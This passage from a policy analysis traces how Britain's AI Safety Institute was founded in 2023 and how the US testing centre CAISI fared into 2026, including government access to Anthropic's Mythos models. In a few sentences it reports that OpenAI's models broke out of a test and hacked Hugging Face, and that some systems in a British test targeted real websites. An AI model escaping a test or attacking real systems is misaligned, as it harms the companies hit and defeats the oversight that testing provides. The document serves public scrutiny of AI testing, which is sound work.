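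For small and poor states, the strongest argument that money is the obstacle is that testing would use funds they could spend on other needs. A finance minister in Nairobi with $13 million for AI can spend it on testing American models or on Kenya's own hospitals, schools and cyber defences. Kenya would learn little from the tests that it couldn't learn from a good British report, if Britain publishes one. India seems to have made a similar choice on a larger scale. According to veda.ng, its programme for safe and trusted AI gets 0.2% of the national AI mission's budget. India could afford a testing team many times over, so the small allocation reflects its priorities more than its means.

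## Britain's decisions in 2023

Britain spends more on testing than the United States because its ministers chose to, and they made the main decisions within about eight months. In March 2023 the government had no team that could test a frontier model. By November it had a permanent institute with £100 million in funding, and nine developers had promised to let governments test their next models before release. These events only partly fit the political explanation, in which leaders' worry about catastrophic risk came first and money, access and people followed.

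### The white paper and the taskforce

The government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation mentioned existential risk only briefly, as a high-impact, low-probability risk. The government planned to have existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection, deal with AI under their existing powers, rather than create a new regulator. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, was still defending this approach at a hearing before MPs in November (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). But he said there was a gap "on the safety side", which the government was investing to fill.

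Warnings about catastrophic risk had reached Downing Street by another route. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation that draws on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, gives an important role to Henry de Zoete, who joined the prime minister's office in 2022 and had worked with OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in Silicon Valley. De Zoete told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that their companies could not fully explain how their own models behaved or say how dangerous the models might be. He arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

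In early 2023 Altman played the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a convincing deepfake of his own voice. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known researchers, warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence, especially what it might persuade people to do. Dunn's interviewees were recalling events from about three years earlier, and some may remember the warnings as more decisive than they were.

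On 24 April, Sunak and the technology secretary announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. They made it responsible for speeding up Britain's own capability in the technology, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists "sovereign" national capabilities among the aims, along with making Britain a science and technology superpower by 2030. Business Connect Magazine reported that the government also called safety and reliability the greatest capability it could develop, but mainly because the public and business would then trust AI enough to adopt it.

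The £100 million is weak evidence that fear of a catastrophe led the government to commit it. Sunak had probably heard some of the warnings by then, but the government justified the spending on the grounds of economic growth and national standing, which might have been reason enough. Over the next six months, Sunak and his advisers redirected the budget from building AI to testing it.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, helped to design the AI taskforce that spring on the model of the Vaccine Taskforce, according to TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024). The Vaccine Taskforce had secured Britain's Covid vaccines in 2020 under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who reported directly to the prime minister. The AI taskforce would also have its own money and a chair from outside government. Until the government found a chair, Clifford advised Sunak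 and the technology secretary on how to set up the taskforce.

### The developers' chiefs and an outside chair

Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on 24 May. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), discussed risks ranging "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as quoted in The National (2023). Six days later the same three executives signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak responded that the government was looking at the issue very carefully.

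In June the government made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* describes him as an investor in more than 40 start-ups. In April he had written in the Financial Times that a race to "God-like AI" could lead to "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The government probably would not have picked him if it had mainly wanted a British rival to ChatGPT. Sunak said in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce was "empowered with authority and agility".

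The same month Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* reported that it was unclear whether the taskforce had secured this access. In November Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Britain was still negotiating the contracts with the three companies, and that they were "hugely complex" because of worries about commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The terms included logging-free access, meaning that a company would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of its model. Britain had not asked for the models' weights (their trained parameters), because it wanted to test each model in the form the public would get.

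The developers made their promise in June, when Britain barely had a team. Ministers wrote on 2 November, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that building the team had taken four months. Britain therefore can't have won the promise by offering expertise. Sunak's personal request and the companies' own wish to involve governments probably helped. Google DeepMind's London base may also have mattered. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, Clifford calls the company's presence "very significant" because it gave politicians access to Hassabis and his colleagues.

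Britain got a promise of access first, then staff, and then working access. Expertise may have mattered more once the promise had to become a contract and then a useful test. A developer's lawyers have to decide, section by section, what outsiders may see, and a government without researchers would hardly know what to ask for.

### Bletchley Park and the institute

The government told the UK Parliament that it had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. By then the government was preparing an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Hogarth wrote in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, that the research team had tripled and now had 11 partner organisations.

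Clifford, who spent ten weeks as one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the prime minister's reasoning to the MPs. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Companies would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion, and not even their makers could predict what those models would be able to do. Releasing them would give unknown capabilities to anyone who wanted them, including people who wished Britain harm. Clifford told ChinaTalk that Sunak believed there was only a limited time to act. This argument requires a leader to accept only that capabilities are rising fast and that nobody can predict them, not that human extinction is certain.

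The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and agreed to a joint report on the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

The testing pledge came from a smaller meeting on the second day. Nine developers took part: seven that had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, the French company Mistral, and Elon Musk's AI company. They agreed to work with governments, including national-security bodies, to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The governments involved were the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. When an MP asked about the pledge's legal force, Clifford said the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

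The same day, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's permanent successor. Under its founding paper, the institute took over only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The science department kept the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, which had been the main selling points in April. Mian told the MPs that the £100 million would cover that financial year and the next, and that similar funding would continue until the end of the decade. The founding paper added the condition that the institute had to show it still needed the money.

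### What the prime minister's support made possible

Other parts of the government had a much harder time with AI in 2023. Dunn describes at least half a dozen bodies competing for money, staff and authority, none of them clearly in charge of AI. One of Dunn's sources said that many of the science department's officials went months without an office, email addresses or equipment. Sunak could spare the taskforce much of this by putting his own advisers to work on it, choosing a chair from outside the civil service, and personally asking the heads of the companies for access.

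Clifford's account supports this. He told ChinaTalk that the institute had avoided many of the usual frictions of government, either because its focus was narrow or because some ordinary public-sector barriers had been lifted. When his interviewer pointed out that he had benefited from new organisations, funding and "top cover" (protection from above), Clifford agreed that he had been playing "on easy mode". He also thought the institute's clear mission and strong first recruits had made it easier to attract others.

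Sunak's support did not lead to a law. The committee had asked for a narrow AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, but Sunak left it out. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, argued that Britain was already behind the United States, which was giving federal agencies detailed instructions on AI. Mian replied that regulators had not shown that they lacked powers, and that Britain was moving very quickly on safety. Both had a point, because they were talking about different things. A prime minister can fund a research body in a few months without asking Parliament for new powers, while a bill takes much longer and gives opponents time to organise. Because Sunak chose to set up the institute without a law, it could be built quickly but needed the companies' consent to access their models.

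### Template, prestige or influence

The Vaccine Taskforce explains much of the speed with which Britain set up its AI institute, but not why ministers wanted one. It was a recent success they could copy, so they didn't have to argue from scratch that an investor with direct access to the prime minister could run a public body. But they could have used the same template to build a British language model, and in April that was roughly the plan. The United States also had a vaccine programme to copy, the much larger Operation Warp Speed, yet it gave its AI institute only a small budget.

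A second interpretation is that Britain was looking for a role. It had left the European Union, which was writing its own AI law, and Google had owned Britain's leading AI company since 2014. Dunn concludes that Sunak had no choice but to have Britain convene discussions. Clifford puts the same idea more flatteringly, saying Britain was "small and nimble enough" to do what larger AI powers could not.

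The summit fits the view that Sunak wanted prestige. It ended with him interviewing Musk on stage, which the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* calls "silly", though it judges the summit a very good idea and well executed. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* also finds that the summit achieved its aims, but questions whether Downing Street needed to give Musk so much control over how the interview came across. The AI Safety Institute fits this view less well. A prime minister who wanted only prestige could have stopped at the summit, but Sunak also paid for a technical team whose most sensitive results nobody outside government would ever read. He very likely wanted both the prestige and the tests, and the public record doesn't allow us to separate the two motives.

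Critics thought that developers and funders who worry about extinction had influenced the government. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic. The critics' main target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. Some of its donors pay for work on catastrophic risk, and such donors funded three of the four partner organisations in one of the taskforce's early announcements. In June 2023 Clifford told a conference of effective altruists in London that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge complained that the summit left out the policies people cared about. Others feared that talk of future disasters would draw attention away from bias, privacy and copyright.

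A government spokesperson disputed that the movement had shaped policy. Clifford told the MPs that one of the taskforce's presentations at the summit had been about bias. It showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. The best counter-argument came from Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies with the movement. He said think tanks had been petitioning the government about existential risk for years, and he doubted that they had become any better at it. If they hadn't, something else must explain the change in policy, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. The network probably influenced policy by supplying people and ideas once ministers wanted them. That would help explain why the taskforce concentrated on extreme risks, though not whether it was right to do so.

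Developers had their own reasons to cooperate, since voluntary testing gave them contact with security experts and put no legal duties on them. The charge that the arrangement suited them is therefore fair. But not all of them wanted the attention to safety. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the government was "putting people off AI". Meta still signed the November pledge, which suggests that signing required companies to give up little.

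### Governments that heard the same warnings

The White House heard from OpenAI and Anthropic before Downing Street did. It responded with voluntary commitments from companies, a broad executive order and an institute of its own, but never matched the British budget. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described the risks in her annual address in language that Clifford found very similar to Sunak's. The EU put most of its effort into legislation.

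At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration accepting that AI could do serious and even catastrophic harm. A year later, the AI Safety Institute counted ten institutes or equivalents in the new Network, including itself. The other 19 signatories, including Germany, Italy and India, had not joined.

The testing pledge allows a closer comparison, because the developers made it to ten countries. Public evidence of tests on unreleased models in 2024 exists only for Britain and the United States. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia had received the same pledge. Their position was somewhat different, since Britain also had separate promises from three companies and the United States had authority over most of the nine developers. Still, the other eight countries could have asked the companies to honour the pledge, and few of them had anyone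 ready to run the tests. Mian told the MPs that Britain seemed "a good bit ahead" of its peers because it had started early. Clifford was surprised at how unusual Britain was in building a team at all.

Hearing or signing a warning was clearly not enough. In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also gave the subject a great deal of his own time, as Mian confirmed, when money for AI was already available. A fair test of salience would compare the hours that Sunak and other leaders spent on catastrophic risk in 2023, but nobody seems to have collected those figures. Without them, it is too easy to infer that Sunak cared more than other leaders from the fact that Britain built more.

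The British record suggests that Sunak's attention determined what the £100 million was for, helped secure the developers' promises before there was a team to use them, and protected the taskforce while it hired. Without him, Britain would probably still have spent money on AI that year, but it would have been much less likely to have a working test team by November.

### After Sunak

Sunak lost the July 2024 election. That November, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year and that the Labour government planned to give it a basis in law. But attitudes at the top of government had changed. The same month, according to Dunn, Hassabis spoke to the new cabinet and presented AI as a solution to the government's problems. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, told his ministers to be optimistic about it. In February 2025, the government renamed the institute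 the AI Security Institute.

The institute's budget grew at this point, which suggests that the institute did not depend on a leader's fear of catastrophe. The original £100 million covered two financial years, an average of £50 million a year. Labour allocated £66 million for 2025-26, about a third more before adjusting for inflation. Sunak's promise of funding for the decade may have helped, but it was conditional and Labour could have dropped it.

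Labour had stronger reasons to keep the institute than the previous government's promise. It could claim the institute as a national success, and did so in the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, where the technology secretary cited Britain's leadership on AI safety as a model for its ambitions in the rest of AI. He had commissioned the plan from Clifford, so one of the taskforce's designers was now advising Labour. Other governments and some developers had also adopted Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests, and institutes abroad had followed the British example. Carpenter's theory of bureaucratic autonomy predicts that a strong reputation and varied allies will protect an agency in roughly this way.

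By 2026 supporters were defending the institute with arguments that had little to do with extinction. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), written when Andy Burnham became prime minister that July, argues that early access to models helps national security and growth, and that the institute gives Britain something to offer the United States and China. It also says that an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people, in companies that check AI systems for others, has grown up around the institute. That is a lot to credit to an institute with about 100 technical staff, but it shows how a testing body can appeal to a government mainly interested in jobs. In UK Sovereign AI's *24 months*, a technology secretary called it an institute "that the world relies on".

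Making few enemies probably also helped the institute. It can't block a release or fine a company, so developers have little reason to lobby against it. Closing it would also save very little money. According to Eastern Eye, some early critics feared that it would slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own work. Those complaints had faded by August 2026, when the institute was finding behaviour that the developers had not expected.

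The institute also survived a serious mistake. In July 2026 it gave models unrestricted internet access during a test, and 10 of the 122 systems under evaluation targeted real websites, according to Eastern Eye. The institute admitted that it should have supervised them more closely, halted some of its testing and reported itself to the data-protection regulator. Three months later the government promised it another £120 million. By then AI-driven hacking was in the news and attention to the risks was high again, so the extra money is weak evidence of how the institute would fare without that attention. The quieter period under Starmer is better evidence, and it suggests that although Britain needed a worried prime minister to found the institute, it did not need one to keep it running.

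That conclusion has a limit, because Starmer never tried to close the institute or cut it sharply. The institute has therefore not yet faced Carpenter's test of autonomy, which is whether politicians defer to it even when they want something else. A founding law would give it some protection if a prime minister turned against it. Labour announced its plan for one in 2024, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that two years later the institute still had no legal power over developers.

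## The United States from 2023 to 2026

Britain built its institute while the companies it wanted to test were mostly subject to American law. The United States had those companies under its jurisdiction throughout this period, but the presidency changed hands and the White House changed its position on testing, so we can compare how the American centre fared under two presidents. If hosting the developers enables a government to examine frontier AI, the centre should have fared about equally well under both. If political backing matters more, its funding, leadership and freedom to publish should have changed with the White House's interest in testing. The comparison is imperfect because the models also became much better at hacking over the same three years, which gave other officials reasons to want control of the testing.

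### A new name for the same work

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order assigning several AI tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute to help with them. Members of Congress from both parties had doubts, more about the science than about testing itself. According to Focus Technica's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, six members of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director that December. They worried that the institute would fund outside groups whose research nobody could check, in a field whose findings were "often self-referential". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who was one of the six, later wrote the bill to make the centre permanent.

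OpenAI and Anthropic signed their voluntary testing agreements in 2024, within about a year of the institute's founding, and the agreements outlasted Joe Biden's presidency. In June 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", but two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it continued to test and research frontier models as it had under Biden.

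CAISI also tested foreign models. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's consent because the models were open-weight.

The centre's budget stayed at $10 million a year after a less sympathetic president took office and after AI hacking became front-page news.

### Three directors in four months

The White House's treatment of the centre changed much more in 2026. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director, and four days later the White House forced him out. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. If they are right, the centre lost a respected expert because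 the government was feuding with one of the companies the centre tests. Hosting a developer can apparently make such quarrels more likely, since a domestic company is also involved in domestic politics.

His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, left after three months. An official said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in November. News of Fall's departure came out on 20 July, a day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

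In May the centre announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on testing. Neither Hindustan Times nor Transformer reports that anyone cancelled the agreements, so the centre may have gained access to three more companies' models without being allowed to publicize it.

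Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks developers to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Submission is voluntary. About a week later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect.

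This may reflect caution, which is reasonable because a public report on what a model can attack may help attackers. But some officials told the Wall Street Journal that they saw a struggle for control, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. They complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo from the same week listed security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats.

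The official reason for the halt has also become less convincing. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then the White House had met its deadline for drawing up a voluntary testing framework, though it hadn't said what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Three months later, the centre was still publishing nothing.

OpenAI sided with the centre and called for it to have more money and responsibilities. This served the company's own interests, because it already knew CAISI's testers, and a process run by security officials might delay a release for reasons the company couldn't predict.

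Stopping publication doesn't reduce the government's ability to examine a model, but it prevents everyone else from judging how good the tests are. It also deprives the centre of the public reputation that, according to Daniel Carpenter's theory of agency autonomy, would help it resist the next order.

### Good tests, little influence

The centre's problem that summer was more that few people had to listen to it than that it lacked access or skill. Transformer describes the centre's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

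Yet the centre had only a marginal role in the Commerce Department's decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The administration made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a contest between people with influence over the president. It lists seven officials who, according to Politico's reporting, took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, and none of them worked at the centre.

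Outsiders can't easily rule out that the tests had an effect, because a short technical briefing can change a minister's mind without the press reporting it. But several of the later arguments Transformer describes were about relations with industry, on which test results have little bearing.

The British institute can't stop a release either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so someone who knows the test results has a regular channel to the head of government. The American centre had to go through NIST and then the Commerce Department. It had a mandate of sorts, but that mandate didn't bring its findings to the people making the decisions.

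### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI therefore became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The same day, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits.

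Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. So far it looks more like a committee of senior officials than the new operational body its name suggests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three deputies run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice president and the defence secretary among the members, and says the group will submit its findings to Trump and his chief of staff.

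The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to do its work. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The Force also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. A separate working group under Clayton and Cairncross deals with the accord.

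None of the published accounts mentions testers. The closest measure is a plan for developers to warn the government about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House summary quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. (A jailbreak is a way to make a model ignore its safety rules.) Such warnings would be useful, but they would cover only what a company has noticed and chosen to report. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own model had hacked Hugging Face, according to a letter from ten members of Congress in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

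The Force's leaders seem aware of the gap. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes Scott Kupor, the personnel chief, as saying on 12 October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". But he said the Force was still considering independent verification. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance. Somebody in government would then have to understand the audits, and CAISSI is the obvious candidate.

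In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, as carried by ABC News, doesn't name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Such an arrangement leaves the Commerce Department formally responsible for the centre but makes it harder for Congress to find out who gives the instructions.

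### The bill to put the centre into law

CAISSI exists because two administrations supported it, and a later one could close it. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give it a basis in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, a few weeks after the halt in publication. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the acronym CAISI.

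The bill only authorises the $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. According to Transformer's sources, he withdrew it because a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a spending ceiling. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

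Hostility alone therefore doesn't explain the shortage of money. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, both supported a higher figure. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports. A programme with support in both parties and the White House can still stay small if none of its supporters makes it a priority over other spending.

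In September the ten members of Congress, including Obernolte, asked House leaders to take up AI oversight bills immediately. Instead, the House left a day early for a recess that ran through the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House. The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363 by the start of December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

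Its prospects in the new Congress look reasonable. Lofgren's party will control the committee, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The House also has a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to investigate AI malfunctions through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. That shows real interest, though published reports from a testing centre would be a better source.

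A law would make the centre harder to abolish, and Transformer argues that it would also help to attract staff. It would give less protection against what happened in 2026, because the White House could probably still choose the director, and officials could still tell the centre not to publish its findings unless the law required publication. The law also wouldn't oblige developers to take part. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes a separate proposal from August that would let the centre ask developers how much of their research is done by their own AI systems. One of the proposal's sponsors stressed that participation would remain voluntary.

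### What hosting the developers gives a government

The American record supports the leverage explanation on one point. Access continued through a change of president, a change of name and three changes of leadership, and it seems to have widened in May 2026. The government also did more than ask for tests. It cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. In September the government reportedly asked developers to hold new models back from Britain. No other government could have done all this, because the companies are subject to American export controls and have many other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

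None of that required a large testing team, which may be part of the reason the United States didn't build one. A White House that can telephone a developer's chief executive, or stop a release through the Commerce Department, may feel less need to find out for itself what the model can do. Britain has no such power, so it has to offer something useful in return for access. This is speculative, but it fits the fact that the United States has the most authority over developers yet spends much less on its testing centre than Britain does.

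Hosting AI developers also creates opposition to testing, because a country with developers has more to lose from a delay than one without them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow releases and hinder innovation, whichever agency did it.

In 2026 US officials became much more worried about AI and hacking, but the civilian centre lost influence. The political explanation therefore also needs correcting, since its simplest version predicts that a testing body will gain when leaders become more worried. The new attention went to people whose job was cybersecurity or finance, such as Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In Britain in 2023, the worried leader was building a team from scratch and could put his own people in charge. The United States already had a team, and the newly worried officials wanted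 the work closer to themselves.

### Is American capacity larger than it looks?

The analysis so far assumes that CAISSI is the American government's main tester, which may be wrong. The United States may have plenty of testing capacity elsewhere, in the National Security Agency, in the national laboratories that look after nuclear weapons, and in private companies and non-profits that test models for developers. If so, comparing CAISSI's budget with the British institute's would miss most of what the Americans can do. The June memo fits this reading, and so does the halt in publication if its purpose was to move testing to people who don't publish.

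The security agencies are the stronger part of the case because whatever they learn belongs to the government, but how much they test is hard to establish. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal still described CAISI as the government's main body for testing models before release, so any large shift away from it was probably recent.

Private evaluators add to a government's capacity to examine frontier AI only if officials can commission the tests or see the full results. The United States has many such evaluators, and a government can use them, as Britain did with SpecterOps. But if a developer pays the auditor and the auditor reports to the developer's board, the government learns only what they pass on. The September accord seems to create this arrangement, and ABC News notes that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

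Some people told the Associated Press that CAISSI's new link to the White House could also help the centre, because closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. British experience lends this some support, since the government promised the AI Security Institute its extra £120 million soon after announcing the institute's move into the prime minister's department. The American executive branch can also find some money without a new appropriation, as it did with the centre's $10 million technology loan.

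Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. They have the better evidence so far, because in the seven months before the Associated Press story the White House had removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped CAISI's reports. After moving closer to the prime minister, the British institute kept publishing its results, including unflattering ones about its own mistakes. If CAISI's reports reappear in 2027, or its budget grows, the optimists will have a case. A bigger budget without the reports would be harder to interpret, because people outside the government couldn't tell whether it was examining models more thoroughly.

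## Which governments got early access to models in 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so every government that wanted the model had to ask for it. Mythos is a useful comparison because every government was dealing with the same company and product. Britain's AISI published test results within a week of the announcement. Japan's government got the model in June, and the European Commission confirmed only in September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing a version of it. In June, and apparently again in September, the US government interrupted foreign access to new models.

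### Testing a model and defending with it

Governments wanted Mythos for two purposes. A testing body wants to examine the model itself, so it needs the model early and with as few restrictions as possible. A finance ministry or a bank wants to run the model on its own software and repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats access for governments, outside evaluators and defenders separately because developers have dealt with each group differently.

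Anthropic shared Mythos mainly with defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme started with 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Defenders learn something about a model's abilities from using it, but a bank that runs Mythos on its payment system mostly learns about the payment system, and has little reason to spend weeks trying to get round the model's safeguards. Access for defence therefore adds little to a government's ability to scrutinise models.

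### Who got Mythos, and when

The table gives the dates that governments, companies and the press have made public. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 for general use, with extra safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 13 April | UK AISI | Tested Mythos Preview | Testing |
| 12 May | Japan | US treasury secretary said access would come within two weeks | Defence |
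| Late May | ENISA | Anthropic offered access | Under negotiation |
| 2 June | Japan | Government and several financial institutions got Mythos | Defence |
| By 9 June | UK AISI | Tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release | Testing |
| 12 June | All foreign nationals | US ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models | Both |
| 26 June | "Trusted partners" | US allowed partial return of Mythos 5 | Not public |
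| 30 June | All foreign nationals | US lifted the order | Both |
| 1 September | US organisations only | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 | Both |
| By 10 September | ENISA | Was testing Mythos 5, without access to 5.1 | Testing |
| 24 September | UK AISI | Press reported a US request to hold back new models | Testing |
| 11 October | UK AISI | Press reported that the US had dropped the request | Testing |

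Britain most likely got early access because AISI was technically useful to developers. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how its specialists find vulnerabilities in developers' systems and help strengthen the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. A developer that gives AISI a model can therefore expect a list of problems to fix. Ministers also made quick use of the results, citing AISI's tests in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) on 15 April to warn companies that Mythos was a substantial step up in cyber attack capability.

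Anthropic has not explained why it chose AISI. Britain was also a close American ally and had a cooperation agreement with the company. But the alliance alone can't explain why Britain got access first, because Japan, another close ally with its own safety institute, had to wait until June.

Japan got access to Mythos through finance ministers. On 12 May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that Japan's government and companies would have the model within two weeks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). In the meantime, Japan's financial regulator told banks to treat such models as a matter for top management and to consider shutting down systems as a precaution if other defences failed. Access came on 2 June, a week later than Bessent had said. Katayama said that Japan would use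 the model to prepare for threats to its financial industry. Neither of the two Jiji reports mentions Japan's AI Safety Institute.

Bessent may have had less influence than this suggests. Jiji Press reported in *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* that Anthropic gave Mythos to about 150 companies and organisations in more than 15 countries on the same day, so he may only have known about a plan that already included Japan. Either way, Japan's finance minister heard Anthropic's delivery date from the American government, a month before that government imposed any formal restrictions.

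The EU sought access through regulatory talks, which were the slowest channel. After European lobbying, Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May. The two sides then spent months arguing about the type and scope of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Washington's June order complicated the talks, but it was in force for 18 days of a delay of about 15 weeks. Foreign institutions' access stayed uncertain after the order ended, so the United States probably caused more than 18 days of the delay, but the disagreement over terms began before the order.

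The EU AI Office has powers under the AI Act to demand access to models, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. ENISA does not enforce the Act, so Anthropic may have found it easier to accept. OpenAI was more accommodating than Anthropic. By early June it had decided to let the European Commission use its restricted cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Chatham House.

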